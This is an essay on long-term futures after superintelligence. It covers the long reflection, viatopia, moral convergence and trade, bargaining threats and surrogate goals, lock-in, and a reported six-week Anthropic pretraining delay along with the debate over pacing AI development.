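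Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that people could sustain a long reflection for 10,000 years without harming themselves or the environment. Stocker also suspects that moral philosophy needs real situations to work on. A related worry, raised in *the long reflection as the great stagnation*, is that restrictions on physical progress would weaken people's reasoning and capacity for moral progress. Nobody in 1700 could have written sensible rules for organ donation, for example. Supporters can reply that only irreversible steps have to wait, so people could still try out new laws and medicines. But some of the most informative experiments would be hard to undo. A town that created a thousand digital minds to see how they lived could not end the experiment without killing them or finding them somewhere else to live.

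### Viatopia, utopia and one problem at a time

MacAskill now prefers the broader idea of viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as a stage at which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future will be. The long reflection is one proposal for what a viatopia could look like. A newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, adds that the reflection might not take long, because superintelligence could do so much thinking so quickly.

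The newsletter also defines a viatopia exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. A society with a 60% chance of a future worth 0.9 and a 40% chance of one worth nothing has an expected value of 0.54, so it qualifies. If a quarter of those worthless futures were instead as bad as the best feasible future is good, at −1, the expected value would fall to 0.44 and the society would not qualify. A viatopia therefore has to avoid terrible futures as well as reach excellent ones.

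A utopian describes the ideal society and tries to build it directly. MacAskill objects that later generations have usually been horrified by earlier utopias. In Plato's *Republic*, the rulers secretly rig the lottery that decides who may have children with whom. The philosopher Karl Popper instead recommended fixing the most urgent problems one at a time, and the writer Kevin Kelly calls a similar approach protopia. Kelly wants a future only slightly better than the present, perhaps by 1% or 2%. A gain of 1% a year would make a society 2.7 times as good after a century. But if AI brings dozens of urgent problems at once, this approach gives little help in choosing between them, and it may favour quick benefits over long-term safety.

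MacAskill compares viatopia to the higher ground lost hikers should head for even if they don't know where they are going. His provisional list of requirements includes wealth, scientific knowledge, low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid wars, and debates in which better arguments tend to win. Nearly everyone would want these things, but the list doesn't cover how to get them. Wealth and knowledge could equip a dictator, so it matters which items on the list come first.

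The philosopher Stephen Cave is more sympathetic to utopias. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, Cave (2026) argues that averting apocalypse is not enough and that people must decide which transformations they want. After considering the turmoil of the twentieth century, Cave proposes a pragmatic utopianism based on humility and hope. Cave also wants AGI to help establish the conditions for human flourishing, so the disagreement with MacAskill is partly one of emphasis. Concrete visions have the advantage of being easier to campaign for, or object to, than "preserving optionality", because voters can see what they would get from a proposal for a three-day working week and free treatment for ageing. Such proposals become dangerous mainly when somebody has the power to impose one on everybody else.

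### Would people come to agree?

A viatopia works only if people use their freedom to choose a good future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, considers whether most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. To do so, they would have to want whatever is best, even if they had never cared about it before. A woman who gives to famine relief because she pities the hungry might not switch if she learned that another cause mattered more.

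There are several reasons for hope. People with very different beliefs already agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable, and most countries have turned against slavery. Many moral disputes are really about facts, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia, and superintelligent advisers could settle those. Enormous wealth might make people more generous, because a tenth house adds less to its owner's happiness than the first.

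MacAskill and Moorhouse think these reasons are weaker than they look. Health is useful for almost any goal, so agreeing about health reveals little about people's goals. Once technology can shape minds precisely, someone who values only pleasure may want endless, uniform bliss, which someone who values achievement would consider a waste. People today have also done very little moral reflection, and small differences between their views may grow as they do more. Similarly, two walkers who set off one degree apart are 17 centimetres apart after ten metres, but nearly three kilometres apart after 160 kilometres.

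Social pressure explains some of the present agreement. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Moral progress has also often depended on protests and strikes by the victims, but chickens on factory farms can't organise, and companies could design digital minds that never complain.

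Wealth also hasn't made people especially generous so far. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Better advice may not change this, because people can choose their advisers. A politician usually hires people who share his outlook and asks them how to achieve his aims, not whether his aims are wrong.

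If there are moral truths, they may be strange and demanding, and people might ignore them or avoid learning them. If there are none, people will reflect from different starting points by different methods, and nothing will draw them to the same conclusion. Even two people who agree that only happiness matters would still have to agree on which experiences are happiest and what kind of brain produces them with the fewest resources.

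This is a good argument against expecting agreement on every detail. Whether people need that much agreement depends on how narrow the range of very good futures is. Someone who thinks a free and comfortable solar system would achieve most of the possible value can accept much rougher agreement. MacAskill first estimated that the future, if humanity survives, would have under 1% of the value of the best feasible future. He raised this to about 10% after encountering some of the arguments for convergence and trade, then settled on 5 to 10%.

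### Gains from moral trade

People who never agree can still make deals. Suppose a home group cares mostly about the stars near Earth, and a growth group wants as many happy people as possible anywhere. The home group values all the nearby stars at 90 points and all the distant ones at 10. The growth group values them at 1 and 99, because there are so many more distant stars. If each group owns half of both kinds, each gets 50 points. If they trade so that the home group has all the nearby stars and the growth group has all the distant ones, the home group gets 90 points and the growth group gets 99.

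A small minority can gain too. If the growth group owns only 1% of each kind, it starts with 1 point and the home group with 99. It could offer its nearby stars in exchange for 5% of the distant ones. The home group would gain 0.9 points and lose 0.5, while the growth group would rise to almost 6. The home group would give up at most 9% of the distant stars in this trade. If it did not care about distant stars, it could give them all up without losing any points.

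MacAskill and Moorhouse think trades between groups with different values are the most likely route to a near-best future if few possible futures are that good. AI could make these trades easier by finding deals nobody had thought of and by enforcing contracts that neither side can break. Sometimes two groups can use the same resources to get what they each want. If one values bliss and the other wisdom, they might create minds that are both very happy and very wise.

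Trade achieves much less when two groups want the same resources for different purposes. If one religion wants to cover every planet with temples to its god and another wants temples to a different god, neither has much to offer the other. An environmentalist would be a better trading partner for both. Rich people may also run out of easily satisfied wants and start competing for galaxies, perhaps just to own more than their neighbours. As a rough guess, if one person in 1,000 is altruistic at the time of the bargain, altruists will make up about one in 100 of those whose wants grow in proportion to resources.

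The timing of the bargain matters because people who would settle for a long, comfortable life today might demand a galaxy each once they had that life. An early agreement could satisfy them with few resources, but it would commit everyone before they had thought much. One way to avoid this is to guarantee everyone a good life now and leave most of space undivided until later.

### How threats could destroy the gains

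Bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob hates cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't care about it, she can threaten to torture animals unless he gives her some of his land. Whatever he does, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. Decent people may be easier to exploit, because they care about more victims and are less willing to make threats themselves.

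A few threats could do great damage if people carried them out. Suppose 1% of all resources goes into creating misery, and that this misery counts 50 times as much as the happiness the same resources could have produced. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the future is worth 99 − 50 = 49 out of 100. If misery counts more than 99 times as much, the future is worse than extinction.

MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure any legal system could reliably prevent such threats and also be acceptable to everyone. In 2018 Tobias Baumann suggested a partial defence called a surrogate goal. An AI that negotiates for Bob could be built to also care about something harmless, such as whether anyone makes a certain kind of metal sphere. Alice would then threaten to make spheres instead, and no animal would suffer if she carried out the threat. This works only if she believes the AI would give up as much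 to stop the spheres as to stop the torture. Even then, Bob might still lose his land.

### Living apart

People could avoid much of this bargaining by leaving one another alone. Robert Nozick proposed a "meta-utopia" in which many communities pursue their own ideals, nobody can impose theirs on others, and anyone may leave. MacAskill has described a similar world in which the best societies grow because people choose to join them. A writer in Prospect agrees that a society should encourage moral exploration so that better views can win over time, rather than bet everything on one political or religious morality.

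Markets work somewhat similarly. Few people have tried to make the whole world rich, yet trade between people seeking their own gain has done a lot to enrich it. But markets respond to people who can pay, just as communities compete for people who can move. A city whose prosperity depended on miserable digital workers might attract millions of human residents if its owners never let the workers leave. Separate communities would need at least one common rule, that everyone can really leave, and somebody with enough power to enforce it. Giving somebody that power brings back the dilemma between central control and unchecked competition.

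### What superintelligence could decide later

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that many of these problems can reasonably be left to an aligned superintelligence. If people can keep the distant galaxies unclaimed, for instance, they don't have to work out now how best to use them. But superintelligence can't help with decisions that people have to make before it exists, and its advice may come too late if the people who benefit from an early decision can block any change.

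Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), by MacAskill, gives several examples. Developers have to choose whom a superintelligence will obey before it can advise anyone. Governments may soon have to decide what rights AI systems have. If AIs start out as property, the companies that make fortunes from owning them would resist freeing them later. Giving AIs the vote too early could be just as hard to reverse, because they could quickly outnumber human voters. There may also be very little time to debate space settlement, since MacAskill expects perhaps a few years between when officials start taking rapid settlement seriously and when it begins.

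Voting rules show how an early choice can persist despite good advice to change it. Researchers have argued for decades that other methods represent voters better than letting each choose only one candidate. Approval voting, for example, lets people support every candidate they find acceptable. Hardly any major institution has adopted such a method, because the politicians who would have to change the rules owe their seats to the existing ones.

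Leaders may also fail to ask for AI advice in time. MacAskill guesses that society is more likely to rely on it too little than too much, partly because governments buy new technology slowly. He wants developers to build AI forecasters and policy advisers sooner, and donors to pay for AI research on these questions as soon as it is good enough. But officials who depend on AI advice for every hard decision may lose the ability to question it.

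### Safeguards and what they cost

Several of MacAskill's proposals are meant to delay decisions that would be hard to reverse. To stop autocracies from dominating the world, he would consider removing unnecessary obstacles to AI development in democracies, restricting chip exports, and opposing huge American data centres in autocratic countries. These measures could intensify an arms race. They could also leave a single democracy so far ahead that its leaders no longer needed anyone's cooperation, so he would like allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to keep control of parts of the chip supply chain.

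A leading country could make rivals less desperate by promising them a share of the wealth from advanced AI. An 80% chance of winning everything gives the same expected amount as a certain 80% share, but the certain share is much better, because the last fifth of such enormous wealth would add very little. It would be difficult to make a promise that rivals believe.

New laws and institutions could expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join. Talks on a permanent version started five years later and took four more. But an expiry date removes good rules as easily as bad ones. It can also become a formality.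 Congress set sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. Expiry is least useful against a government that has used the time before the deadline to become too strong to remove.

Governments could also postpone claims on space. Otherwise, whoever first captured a large part of the Sun's energy could outgrow everyone else without using force. MacAskill suggests that new space laws make travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement. A limit on claims could also begin only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. Countries would give up almost nothing by agreeing to this today, but complying later would mean giving up vast amounts of energy, and a country that complied would lose badly if another secretly broke the rule.

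A slower intelligence explosion would delay many of these decisions at once, but each country fears that if it slows down, its rival will not. Suppose two countries agree to go slowly. Each gets 3 points a year if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race, while a country that cheats gets 5 in the year before the other notices and both start racing. Cheating gains 2 points once and loses 2 in every later year, so keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if there is at least a 50% chance each year that the contest continues for another year. MacAskill thinks spying would expose cheating fairly quickly. But if a few months of secret progress could win the whole contest, the other country would have no later chance to punish the cheater.

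### Six weeks in November

Anthropic has tried a small delay on its own. On 30 November 2026, Amodei revealed in an essay that the company had put off training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The essay, which StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, gives the delay as at least six weeks, from November to January. It covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

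*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The estimate is small because the company continues its research during the delay, so its next model can start from better methods. The weeks of delay may still be valuable for security, since engineers can use all of them to protect the model's weights.

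Requiring developers to wait before using a new model to help build its successor should have more effect. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that keeping this wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

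Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the benefits are so large. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. He believes that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead. A pause of six weeks, or even several months, makes sense only if researchers are already close to knowing how to align superintelligence.

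Delay may also lead to more deaths. If AI would have prevented all of the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur each day, a three-day delay would mean about 500,000 more deaths, and a year's delay about 62 million. People who call for a pause should acknowledge how serious that is. On the same assumption, a year's delay would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of AI killing all 8.2 billion people by more than about 0.76 percentage points. Bostrom's calculations require a larger reduction in risk, largely because he assumes a higher death rate and counts the years each person would gain. But many of the deaths during a delay would happen anyway, because cures need trials and clinics as well as discoveries. Governments could also slow research on more powerful general systems while speeding up the use of existing AI in medicine.

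### Can a society stay open forever?

An open future has to be protected from those who would close it. MacAskill's list for viatopia includes institutions stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. *What is the "long reflection"?* describes the further objection that eliminating nearly all existential risk would probably require irreversible decisions about world government, space and the enhancement of human minds, even though the reflection was supposed to come before those decisions.

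Under the uncertainty-based definition of lock-in, a permanent guarantee of openness is itself a lock-in, because it rules out any real chance of dictatorship or any other closed future. But it can leave religion, art and most laws as uncertain as before, so it locks in far less than a fixed moral code would. Germany's constitution works a little like this. No parliamentary majority may amend away human dignity or democracy, but the constitution lapses under its own terms if the German people freely adopt another.

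Keeping every decision open forever has drawbacks even if it works. A society that never settled anything could not promise a digital mind that nobody would ever torture it, or give a family lasting ownership of a planet, because a later majority would have to be free to change the rules. A reader of MacAskill's newsletter prefers a viatopia "all the way down", in which people always treat their answers as provisional, because a vision that seems excellent may be narrow. A more moderate rule would make each decision as permanent as the evidence for it justifies. Under that rule, a ban on torture could be far more permanent than a division of the galaxies, since few people would want to reopen the ban every 19 years and almost nobody knows enough to divide up the galaxies.

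The guardians are the weakest part of any such scheme because, like an agency that polices space launches, they could use their power for other ends and remove the options they were meant to keep open. Having their powers expire unless renewed would reduce this risk, as would ending the guardianship once people have made the decisions it was protecting.

### Who decides how fast to go

Another reader of the newsletter objects to the word "we". People have never agreed on where they want to go, so it is unclear who would reflect on humanity's behalf. In November 2026 a single company chose how long its delay would last and what standard its next model had to meet. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous training as well as releases. Lifland sees huge problems with giving the government this power, but thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests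 against their own.

In October 2026 the polling organisation AP-NORC reported that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. This is good evidence that slowing down would be popular in the United States, but much weaker evidence of how long a delay people would accept if it postponed a cancer treatment or let China catch up. American adults also make up only about 3% of the world's population, and the decision would affect everyone else too. An international agreement would give some people in other countries a say through their governments, though those living under dictators would have little influence over what their governments signed.
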